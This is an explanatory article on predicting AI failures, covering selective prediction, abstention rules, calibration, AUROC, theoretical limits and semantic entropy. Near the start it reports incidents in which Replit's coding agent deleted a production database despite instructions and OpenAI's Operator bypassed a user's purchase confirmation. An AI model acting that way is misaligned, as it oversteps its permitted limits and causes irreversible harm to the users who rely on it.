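# Can a Model Reliably Predict When It Is About to Fail?

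## What failure prediction is and how it is scored

Failure prediction is the task of estimating how likely an AI system is to get a particular input or task wrong. It applies to any system whose output someone can later mark right or wrong, such as a program that sorts medical scans into benign and malignant, a robot that picks up objects, a language model that answers questions, or an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. A system that can predict its own errors can stop, ask for help, or hand the case over, and people can focus their checking on the cases most likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis, gives the usual examples: a car slows down when fog degrades its camera image, a diagnostic model that is uncertain about a tumour sends the scan to a radiologist, and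 a lender's model passes an unusual loan application to a human analyst.

High accuracy doesn't make an agent's failures predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable running alone. Another agent with the same success rate might fail only on tasks that involve refunds, and its owner could keep it away from those. The paper lists incidents in which an apparently capable agent failed with no warning. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. Aviation and nuclear engineers measure the predictability of failures separately from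 the failure rate, and the paper applies the same approach to AI.

### What counts as a failure, and when to predict it

The *base model* is the system whose errors are to be predicted. A *failure* is a wrong answer or an unsuccessful task, as judged by a stated outside standard such as an answer key or a test suite. A *failure predictor* is any procedure that gives each case a score for how likely the base model is to fail on it. This definition deliberately allows the score to come from any source. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue for the same broad definition because several research communities had been building such scores for image classifiers and testing them by incompatible rules. Most of the literature reports the score as confidence, where a high value means a low predicted chance of failure.

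Errors in the outside standard can make an agent look overconfident when it isn't. If the answer key is wrong, an agent can solve a task, report high confidence and still be marked as failing. One benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, has an agent play a customer-service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents' confidence matched their results markedly better on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set.

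A failure is also different from an unusual input. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label a kind of ape that was absent from its training pictures, or mislabel an ordinary bear. A detector of unusual inputs would flag the correct answer and miss the error. Much research on such detectors gives failure prediction as its purpose but tests only whether the detector spots unusual inputs.

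Estimating an average failure rate is a different task from predicting individual failures. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a method that monitors a window of many recent inputs and raises an alarm when the window no longer resembles the model's training data. Rabanser's thesis mentions a related tool, the "suitability filter", which tests whether a deployed model's accuracy has dropped by more than an acceptable margin, without needing the correct answers. Either tool can help an operator decide whether to retrain or withdraw a model, but neither can identify the particular patient whose scan the model has misread. Calibrated failure probabilities for individual cases can be added up to give an expected number of failures, but no one can work out from that total which cases will fail.

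Failure can be predicted before an attempt, during it, or after the model has produced an answer. A prediction made beforehand can use only the input, but it can prevent a run that would fail and leaves time to choose a stronger model or a person. A prediction made during the attempt can also use the work done so far. A prediction made after the answer has the most evidence, and for a single question it usually comes soon enough, because nobody has acted on the answer yet. An agent, however, may already have done something irreversible by then, such as deleting a database. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls a confidence score at the final step too late and argues that an agent needs a mid-task estimate of whether stepping in now would change the outcome. This estimate differs from the risk of failure, because two runs can be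 equally likely to fail when only one is still recoverable.

### Answering or abstaining

The simplest use of a failure predictor is to let the system decline to answer. In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Older papers call this classification with a reject option. Chow wrote about it in 1957, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for abstaining and described the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

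Chow's rule follows from assigning a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and *d* to an abstention. If the chance of error on a case is *r*, answering has an average penalty of *r* and abstaining has a penalty of *d*, so the system should abstain when *r* exceeds *d*. If a hospital counts a second look by a radiologist as one fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, then *d* is 0.2 and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure for a yes/no classifier, which answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so even a large error in the predicted probability matters only if it moves the case across a threshold.

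In practice *d* is often hard to set, because harm to a patient and an hour of a doctor's time are measured in different units. An operator can instead fix the highest tolerable error rate and have the system answer as many cases as that allows, or fix the share of cases the system must answer and have it make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of strategy as Chow's is optimal in both cases, with only the threshold changed. The system answers when the chance of error is below the threshold, abstains when it is above, and if necessary decides at random for cases exactly at the threshold. The paper also shows that any score that ranks the cases correctly by risk is enough, even if it isn't a true probability.

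*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two quantities to describe a system that can decline to answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. A system that answers 800 questions out of 1,000 and gets 24 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 3%. The two need to be reported together, because a system can avoid all errors by refusing every question.

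The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening images, describes how to compute it by keeping the fraction of test cases with the highest confidence, deferring the rest, and measuring the error rate among those kept, then repeating this for larger fractions, from a single case up to all of them. A good predictor's curve stays near zero for most of its length and rises at the end, when only the doubtful cases are left to add, while a worthless predictor's curve is roughly flat at the base model's ordinary error rate.

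Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which Jaeger and colleagues recommended as the field's main measure. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a group that included three of the same researchers, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to failures with very high confidence. If the single most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and takes many correct answers to come down. Their alternative divides the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones, so that the area becomes the average risk of an undetected failure. The change substantially reordered the competing methods on five of six data sets, so a claim that one failure predictor beats another may depend on which version of the area is used.

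The curve also combines how often a model makes errors with how well it spots them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, several models whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single model, so its risk-coverage curve lies lower even if it is no better at spotting the errors it does make. This may not matter to someone choosing a product, but it should matter to someone asking whether a model can predict its own failures.

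### Ranking well and stating honest probabilities

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank successes above failures, whatever their absolute level. The standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which measures agents' beliefs about whether a task can be completed, counts a tied pair as half, so a predictor that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence, so taken literally it would give that predictor 0. The difference matters mainly when many cases share a score, as happens when a model answers in round percentages.

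AUROC does not measure how often the base model fails. Jaeger and colleagues show how this can mislead when a method alters the base model while adding a confidence score to it, as some do. If the altered model makes extra mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC goes up even though the system has become worse. An AUROC figure should therefore be reported with the base model's accuracy.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Of the cases given a 70% chance of success, 70% should succeed. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts cases by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The best possible score is zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the result depends on the number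 of bins and where their edges fall, and that these choices can change which method scores best.

The *Brier score* avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It belongs to the *proper scoring rules*, scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. Suppose a task will succeed with probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

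*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Reporting a *q* above or below *p* therefore worsens the expected score, which is also why the Brier score can serve as a reward in training.

Discrimination and calibration are independent of each other, and ten invented tasks are enough to show it. The base model succeeds on seven of them and fails on three. Three predictors give each task a confidence:

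| Predictor | Confidence on the seven successes | Confidence on the three failures | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 99% on all | 95% on all | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Graded | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all | 0.86 | 0 | 0.12 |

The constant predictor assigns every task the average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which task to check. The inflated predictor ranks every success above every failure, but its probabilities are badly off. It assigns a 95% chance of success to three tasks that all fail. The graded predictor ranks tasks less well than the inflated one but has by far the best Brier score.

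Chow's rule with *d* = 0.2 gives a different total penalty for each predictor when the system takes the stated probabilities at face value. The constant predictor puts the chance of error at 30% on every task, so the system abstains on all ten, for a penalty of 2. With the graded predictor, the system answers five tasks correctly and abstains on five, for a penalty of 1. The inflated predictor ranks the tasks perfectly but never puts the chance of success below 80%, so the system answers all ten and gets three wrong. The resulting penalty of 3 is the highest of the three and the same as with no predictor.

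But the inflated predictor is also the easiest to repair. With the threshold at 97%, the system answers all seven successes and abstains on all three failures, for a total loss of 0.6, the lowest possible here. No threshold can separate the constant predictor's successes from its failures. A decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy in 1973, measures the two faults separately. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating cases, plus a term for the base rate. That gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the constant predictor, 0.27 − 0.21 + 0.21 for the inflated one, and 0 − 0.09 + 0.21 for the graded one. The inflated predictor gets the full reward for separation, but its calibration penalty is larger.

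The common recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the confidence scale without changing the order of cases, so, as Rabanser's thesis stresses, they cannot correct a wrong ranking. A good ranking, however, is usable without recalibration. Jaeger and colleagues describe taking a set of cases with known answers, finding the cut-off that filters out 20% of cases or the one that leaves at most 5% errors, and applying it from then on. Calibrated probabilities are needed when somebody uses the number itself, for instance a doctor weighing a stated 70% against other evidence, or an operator who knows *d* but has no cases with known answers from which to find a cut-off.

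In real systems, calibration can improve when discrimination does not. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The GAIA result probably deserves more weight, because GAIA is more varied and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, which is few for a ranking measure even with five runs of each. A developer who looked only at calibration would have reported steady progress at predicting failure, even though the agents were no better at identifying which GAIA tasks they had failed, only at estimating how often they fail.

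### When failures are rare

A detector with good scores can still raise mostly false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 tasks fail, a detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes will flag 160 failures and 980 successes. Only 14% of its 1,140 alarms are real.

The detector accepts 8,860 of the 10,000 tasks, a coverage of 89%, and 40 of those fail, so the failure rate among accepted tasks falls from 2% to about 0.45%. If a person needs five minutes to check a flagged task, checking all the alarms takes 95 hours, or about 36 minutes for each failure found. Checking all 10,000 tasks would take 833 hours, or a little over four hours per failure. In Chow's terms, where an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*, the total cost is 200 without the detector and 40 + 1,140*d* with it. The detector therefore lowers the total as long as *d* is below 160/1,140, or 0.14. This threshold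 equals the 14% chance of error among flagged tasks, because abstaining lowers the total cost only when the chance of error exceeds *d*. The cost of a check is well below 14% of the cost of an error for a bank transfer, but may not be for an autocomplete suggestion.

The answer depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. If the same detector monitors a weaker base model that fails on 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks, it raises 2,400 alarms, of which 1,600, or two-thirds, are real. Its hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC are all unchanged. Each alarm is now much more likely to be correct, but the tasks the detector doesn't flag also fail more often, at a rate of 5.3%. As base models improve, a detector of fixed quality therefore produces a larger share of false alarms, which gives the people who read them more reason to ignore them.

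When failures are rare, the other measures can also make an uninformative predictor look good. A predictor that states a 98% chance of success for every one of the original 10,000 tasks has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0196, much better than the graded predictor's 0.12, but it gives no information about which tasks are more likely to fail. A Brier score is meaningful only when compared with the score from predicting the average success rate for every one of the same cases.

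A reliable failure predictor must rank cases by their risk of failure well enough that acting on its alarms is better than ignoring them at the base rate found in actual use, although chance in the outcomes limits how good the ranking can be. Its percentages must also match observed frequencies, and it must keep meeting both requirements as conditions change. Hospitals buy new scanners and users ask new kinds of questions, so the cases drift away from those used to fit the predictor and choose its threshold. Developers also keep training the base model, sometimes with rewards for answers that merely look right, and a confidence signal that once identified errors may stop doing so after more training.

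## How good a failure predictor can be in principle

On a yes/no task, a good enough error detector can also be used to correct errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 wrong, and a detector flags 120 answers, of which 80 are wrong. Reversing every flagged answer corrects 80 errors but makes 40 right answers wrong. Together with the 20 errors the detector missed, that leaves 60 errors instead of 100. Reversing helps whenever more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, and if the detector flagged every error and nothing else, reversing would leave no errors.

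A detector that flags wrong yes/no answers can be right in most of its alarms only if it has information the base model lacked, or if the base model made poor use of the information it had. If a model makes the best possible use of its information, no detector with the same information can pick out a group of its answers that is wrong more than half the time, because the model would have done better to give the opposite answers there. This argument doesn't rule out a detector whose alarms are mostly false, which can still be useful, but only for deciding which answers to check.

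The best achievable prediction depends on how the remaining uncertainty is spread across questions. Take two models that both make the best use of their information and get about 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The first is always right on 800 questions and has a 50% chance of error on each of the other 200. A predictor that flags those 200 catches every error, with about 100 false alarms and an AUROC of about 0.94. The second model has a 10% chance of error on every question. A stated confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated for it, but nothing distinguishes its errors from its successes in advance, so no predictor can have an expected AUROC above 0.5.

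*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) extends the flipping argument from answers to probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its implied expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The paper proves that a second predictor can improve on this estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some group of cases that the second predictor can pick out. Suppose a model is 90% confident on many scans, and is right on 95% of those from younger patients but only 70% of those from older ones. A predictor that uses age will forecast the model's errors better than the 90% confidence does. But anyone who has that predictor can also use it to lower the model's confidence for older patients to 70%, without changing any answers.

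The converse also holds, except near a probability of 50%. At 50%, the squared error is 0.25 whichever answer is right, so the model's estimate of its own error is correct even if "yes" is really true 90% of the time. In experiments with several types of base model, Gollakota and colleagues found that second predictors gained most where calibration within subgroups was worst.

A predictor can find more errors if it has information the model lacks. For example, a hospital that buys a model to read X-rays may also have the patient's history and a doctor's observations. A predictor that uses these can find errors the model could not have avoided, although the hospital could use the same information to improve the answers.

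### When finding an error does not supply the answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, ruling one out does not identify the right one. Suppose the 1,000 questions had four options each, and someone replaced every flagged answer with one of the other three at random. About 27 of the 80 flagged errors would become right and all 40 flagged right answers would become wrong, so total errors would rise from 100 to about 113. The detector would still be just as useful as before for choosing which answers to send to a person.

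Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding one. If the task is to factor 8,051, one multiplication is enough to reject 79 × 103, which equals 8,137, but not to find the answer, 83 × 97. Similarly, a programmer can write tests that reject a faulty program without knowing how to write a working one.

With a good checker, a model can solve problems it usually fails by trying repeatedly. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts needs ten attempts on average if the checker is always right. This doesn't work when an attempt has irreversible effects, or when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The checker also has to be very accurate. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of accepted solutions are right.

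*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar result for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Suppose a detector labels the original picture correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of it. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels any picture altered by up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an altered picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search can succeed because the original is within range. Any accepted label is correct because every picture in range is within ε of the original. The same relation holds in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

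For a neural network the search is intractable, so a detector can be practical even when the corresponding classifier isn't. But Tramèr argues that the known obstacle to robust classifiers is a lack of data, not computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. He therefore used it to test whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known, and later evaluations broke many of the detectors completely. Unless checking answers is known to be easy for a task, a claim to detect nearly all errors on it deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to have solved it.

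### Answering only where every possible rule agrees

Under strong assumptions, a learner can guarantee that it never errs on the cases it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed a strategy that keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of those rules agree. Suppose the right answer is "no" below some threshold on a line and "yes" above it, and the training cases are "no" up to 3 and "yes" from 5 on. Any threshold between 3 and 5 fits. All of these thresholds give "no" at 2 and "yes" at 6, so the learner answers there, but they disagree at 4, so it abstains. If it then learns that the answer at 4 is "no", it abstains only between 4 and 5.

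The guarantee assumes that the training labels contain no errors or chance variation, and that the true rule is one of those under consideration. The true rule is then among the rules that fit the training data, so any answer they all agree on must be right. No strategy that is certain to avoid errors can answer more cases, because it would have to answer a case on which two fitting rules disagree, and either of them might be true.

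This promise of zero errors doesn't require new cases to resemble the old ones, as many other guarantees do. The share of cases answered does depend on it. With *N* possible rules and *m* training cases from the same source as the new ones, coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

With 100 rules and 1,000 training cases, there is a 95% probability that the learner answers at least 92.8% of new cases. With 10,000 training cases, that minimum rises to 99.3%.

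When a learner considers infinitely many rules, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line separating the "yes" arc from the "no" arc. However many points the learner has seen, a new point on an arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight edges between its known neighbours. Some line that fits all the known points therefore puts the new point on the wrong side, so the learner has to abstain on every new point. They also prove that straight-line rules can achieve useful coverage on easier data, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. Large neural networks are a much harder case because they can fit almost any labelling of their training data. There may be hardly any new inputs on which all the networks that fit the training data agree.

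*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a related requirement for a learner that receives cases one at a time. For each case, the learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", after which it is shown the answer. The number of times it says "I don't know" must have a limit, even if an adversary chooses the cases. With a finite set of possible rules and no noise, a learner can meet this requirement by answering only when all the remaining rules agree, because each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one rule. In the paper's example, the learner predicts whether a fight will break out at a bar, which happens whenever one particular patron is there without another who keeps the peace. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times before it can predict every evening. Memorizing the outcome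 for each possible group of patrons could take 1,024 abstentions.

Never being wrong can require a very large number of abstentions. For rules of the form "all of these features are present", a learner allowed to guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes with *n* features, while one that must not err may have to abstain on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

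If the assumptions fail, the learner can be wrong without any warning, because the rules it considers can all agree even when none of them is right. In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 7 and the "yes" recorded at 5 was a clerical error. The learner will answer "yes" at 6 and be wrong. Or suppose the labels are correct but the true answer goes back to "no" above 8. If the learner has no training cases in that range, it will answer "yes" at 9, because every threshold it considers gives that answer. If it had seen a "no" at 9, no threshold would have fitted the data, and Li and colleagues point out that their procedure detects this.

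A weaker guarantee is still possible when the data are noisy. The learner in El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only where all of these rules agree. With high probability, it then matches the best available rule on the cases it answers. If that rule is wrong on 10% of those cases, the learner is too.

They also turned the idea into a practical score. They refit the model while forcing it to give a case the opposite label, and measure how much its error on the training data rises. If the error hardly changes, the data provide little evidence about that case and the system should abstain. On five of six medical data sets, this ranked cases better than the usual score, the distance from the decision boundary. On the sixth, the two scores did not differ significantly. On one of the five, Pima, abstaining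 by the usual score never brought the error below 8%, while the new score reduced it to zero as the system declined more cases.

### The distance from a perfect ranking

For models without such guarantees, researchers can measure how far a failure predictor falls short of an ideal one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the predictor with an oracle that accepts all of the base model's right answers before any wrong one. Coverage is the share of answers accepted. If the base model's accuracy is *a*, the oracle's accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of *a*, and *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. With a 90% accurate model, the oracle can accept 900 of 1,000 answers without an error, and at 95% coverage it is right on 900 of 950, or 94.7%. The *selective classification gap* is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the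 real system's at the same coverage, and it can be averaged over all coverages to give a single figure.

They attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise, where the input doesn't determine the right answer
- a base model too limited to find the best answer
- a ranking that puts risky cases ahead of safe ones
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical problems, mainly imperfect training and changes in the data

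Noise prevents any predictor from matching the oracle. At 90% coverage, the model that guesses at 200 of its 1,000 questions can reach an expected accuracy of at most 94.4%, while the oracle reaches 100%.

Rabanser and Papernot's printed formula for the second source, model limits, needs correcting because it gives zero whenever the model answers "yes", even if "no" would be better. Suppose "no" is right with 70% probability on every case and the model always answers "yes". At 30% coverage, the oracle is always right and the real system is right 30% of the time. The gap is 70 percentage points, but the printed terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 30. Measuring model limits as the accuracy lost by not giving the best answer adds the missing 40. The experiments measure the whole gap directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

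The first experiments used "two moons", an artificial data set of points in two interlocking crescents. The gap grew when the researchers added noise until the crescents overlapped, and shrank when they replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network. The gap was also larger for photographs on which human labellers disagreed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it was 0.086 for a simple network but only 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50, which are both larger networks.

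A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better failure prediction, because a more accurate model has a smaller gap even if its confidence is worthless. For a predictor that ranks cases at random, the average gap is −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.010 at 99%.

This matters for the study's test of two language models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the larger model had higher accuracy (74.5% against 59.6%) and a smaller gap (0.082 against 0.107). Rabanser and Papernot present the smaller gap as a benefit of greater capacity. But the smaller model's gap is 35% of what random ranking would give at its accuracy, and the larger model's is 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figure is 35% for both. The larger model made fewer errors, but by this measure it was no better at picking them out.

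The gap also widened when the test data changed. The researchers sheared, rotated and shifted the two moons, added blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs, and tested a cancer detector on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Lower accuracy on the changed data would by itself widen the gap, so these experiments don't show how much of the widening came from worse ranking.

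### Why recalibration rarely repairs the ranking

Recalibration that keeps the order of cases also leaves the gap unchanged. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw score for each category by a constant *T* before converting the scores to probabilities. This always keeps the order of cases when there are two categories, but can change it when there are three. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At *T* = 1 their top probabilities are 57.6% and 51.2%, so the first case ranks higher. At *T* = 3 they are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second ranks higher.

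They argue that such swaps are rare because two cases tie only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, since the order can differ at every temperature beyond the tie. Their measurements on CIFAR-100, which Rabanser also reports in his thesis, are better evidence:

| Source of confidence | Simple network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
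| Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the simple network's calibration error but left its gap nearly unchanged. The ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap for every type of network. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training and adds an "abstain" category, also reduced the gap for every type, but by less.

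An ensemble can change the ranking because it adds information. Suppose one network is 90% confident in its label for each of two images. Four other networks also give the first label 90%, but give the second only 40%. The averages are 90% and 50%. Rescaling the first network's scores could not separate the two images, because those scores are identical. Some of the reduction in the gap may come from higher accuracy instead of better ranking.

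The researchers also tested whether the networks' internal features contained information about their errors that their confidence scores did not reflect. They trained a small second network on ResNet-18's internal features to predict its errors, and tracked how its advantage over the model's own confidence changed during training. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew substantially for the ordinary and temperature-scaled models, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

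Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a model is close to the oracle when no second predictor can improve on its confidence. This is true only when noise is low. No predictor can improve on the confidence of the model with a 10% chance of error on every question, yet that model's gap to the oracle is the same as for random ranking.

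## Confidence read from output probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest failure predictors need no extra training. Some use the probabilities the base model already computes, while others run the model several times on the same input and measure how much its answers agree.

### A classifier's probabilities

An image classifier computes a raw score for each category. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest, here 67%, is the *maximum softmax probability*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline that other error detectors should beat. They found that it tends to be higher for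 right labels than for wrong ones, but warned that the probability is misleading on its own because wrong labels can have high probabilities too. The maximum softmax probability has proved hard to beat, and it did best overall in the large benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

*Entropy* uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a classifier assigns three categories probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% for one image, and 60%, 20% and 20% for another. The entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats, so the second image ranks as more doubtful. But if the probabilities are right, the most likely label has a 40% chance of being wrong for either image, so the maximum probability is the better score for deciding whether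 to abstain.

With an ensemble, a third signal is how much the networks disagree. Suppose four networks each give an image a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. On another image, two networks are certain of cat and two are certain of dog. The averaged probabilities are 50% and 50% for both images, which gives an entropy of 0.69. The entropies of the individual networks average 0.69 on the first image and 0 on the second. Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the networks, so it is 0 for the first image and 0.69 for the second. Disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer, while agreement on 50% suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that a single model's probabilities cannot separate these two causes. The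 difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data, but both images are equally likely to be mislabeled.

### Why token probabilities mix wording with fact

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer (ten tokens at 90% each give 35%), so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

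A second problem is that the same fact can be worded in many ways, and averaging doesn't solve it. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "France's capital Paris" 25% of the time. The entropy over these wordings is 1.08 nats, about as high as if the model had split its answers evenly among three cities.

Token probabilities can also make a doubtful answer look certain. When a model reasons in writing first, the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the final token has a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was wrong. On a second attempt, the model may reason differently and reach another answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared entropy at the answer tokens with entropy over eight sampled answers, using eight openly available models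 and five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For one model, entropy at the answer tokens had an AUROC of only 0.389 on one benchmark but 0.803 on another. Entropy over the sampled answers gave much steadier results, with average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879.

In an extreme example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, yet five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.33 nats. A token entropy of zero would make every sample "D", so the samples probably came from a different prompt or a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Any measure based on repeated answers depends on the temperature.

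Althoubi also concludes that, within one model, higher confidence at the answer token can predict a correct answer when reasoning is switched off and a wrong one when it is switched on. He fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. The weights alone don't establish this reversal, because a signal that is helpful by itself can get a negative weight when it overlaps with other signals in the formula.

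Response length takes even less computation to measure. In Althoubi's tests, shorter responses were more often right, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length can also account for signals that appear to measure something else. For one model, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when he removed the effect of length. But length transferred badly, losing 0.079 to 0.220 of AUROC on benchmarks other than the mathematics set used for fitting.

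### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy* measures doubt over meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained to recognize implication.
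3. Take *p* as each group's share of the answers and compute *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* over the groups.

If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *H* is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. *H* is highest, at 2.30, when all ten answers have different meanings, and 0 when they all have the same meaning, whether that meaning is right or wrong. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well as another version that weights the groups by the model's output probabilities.

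Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The result was similar for all the models, which came from three families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

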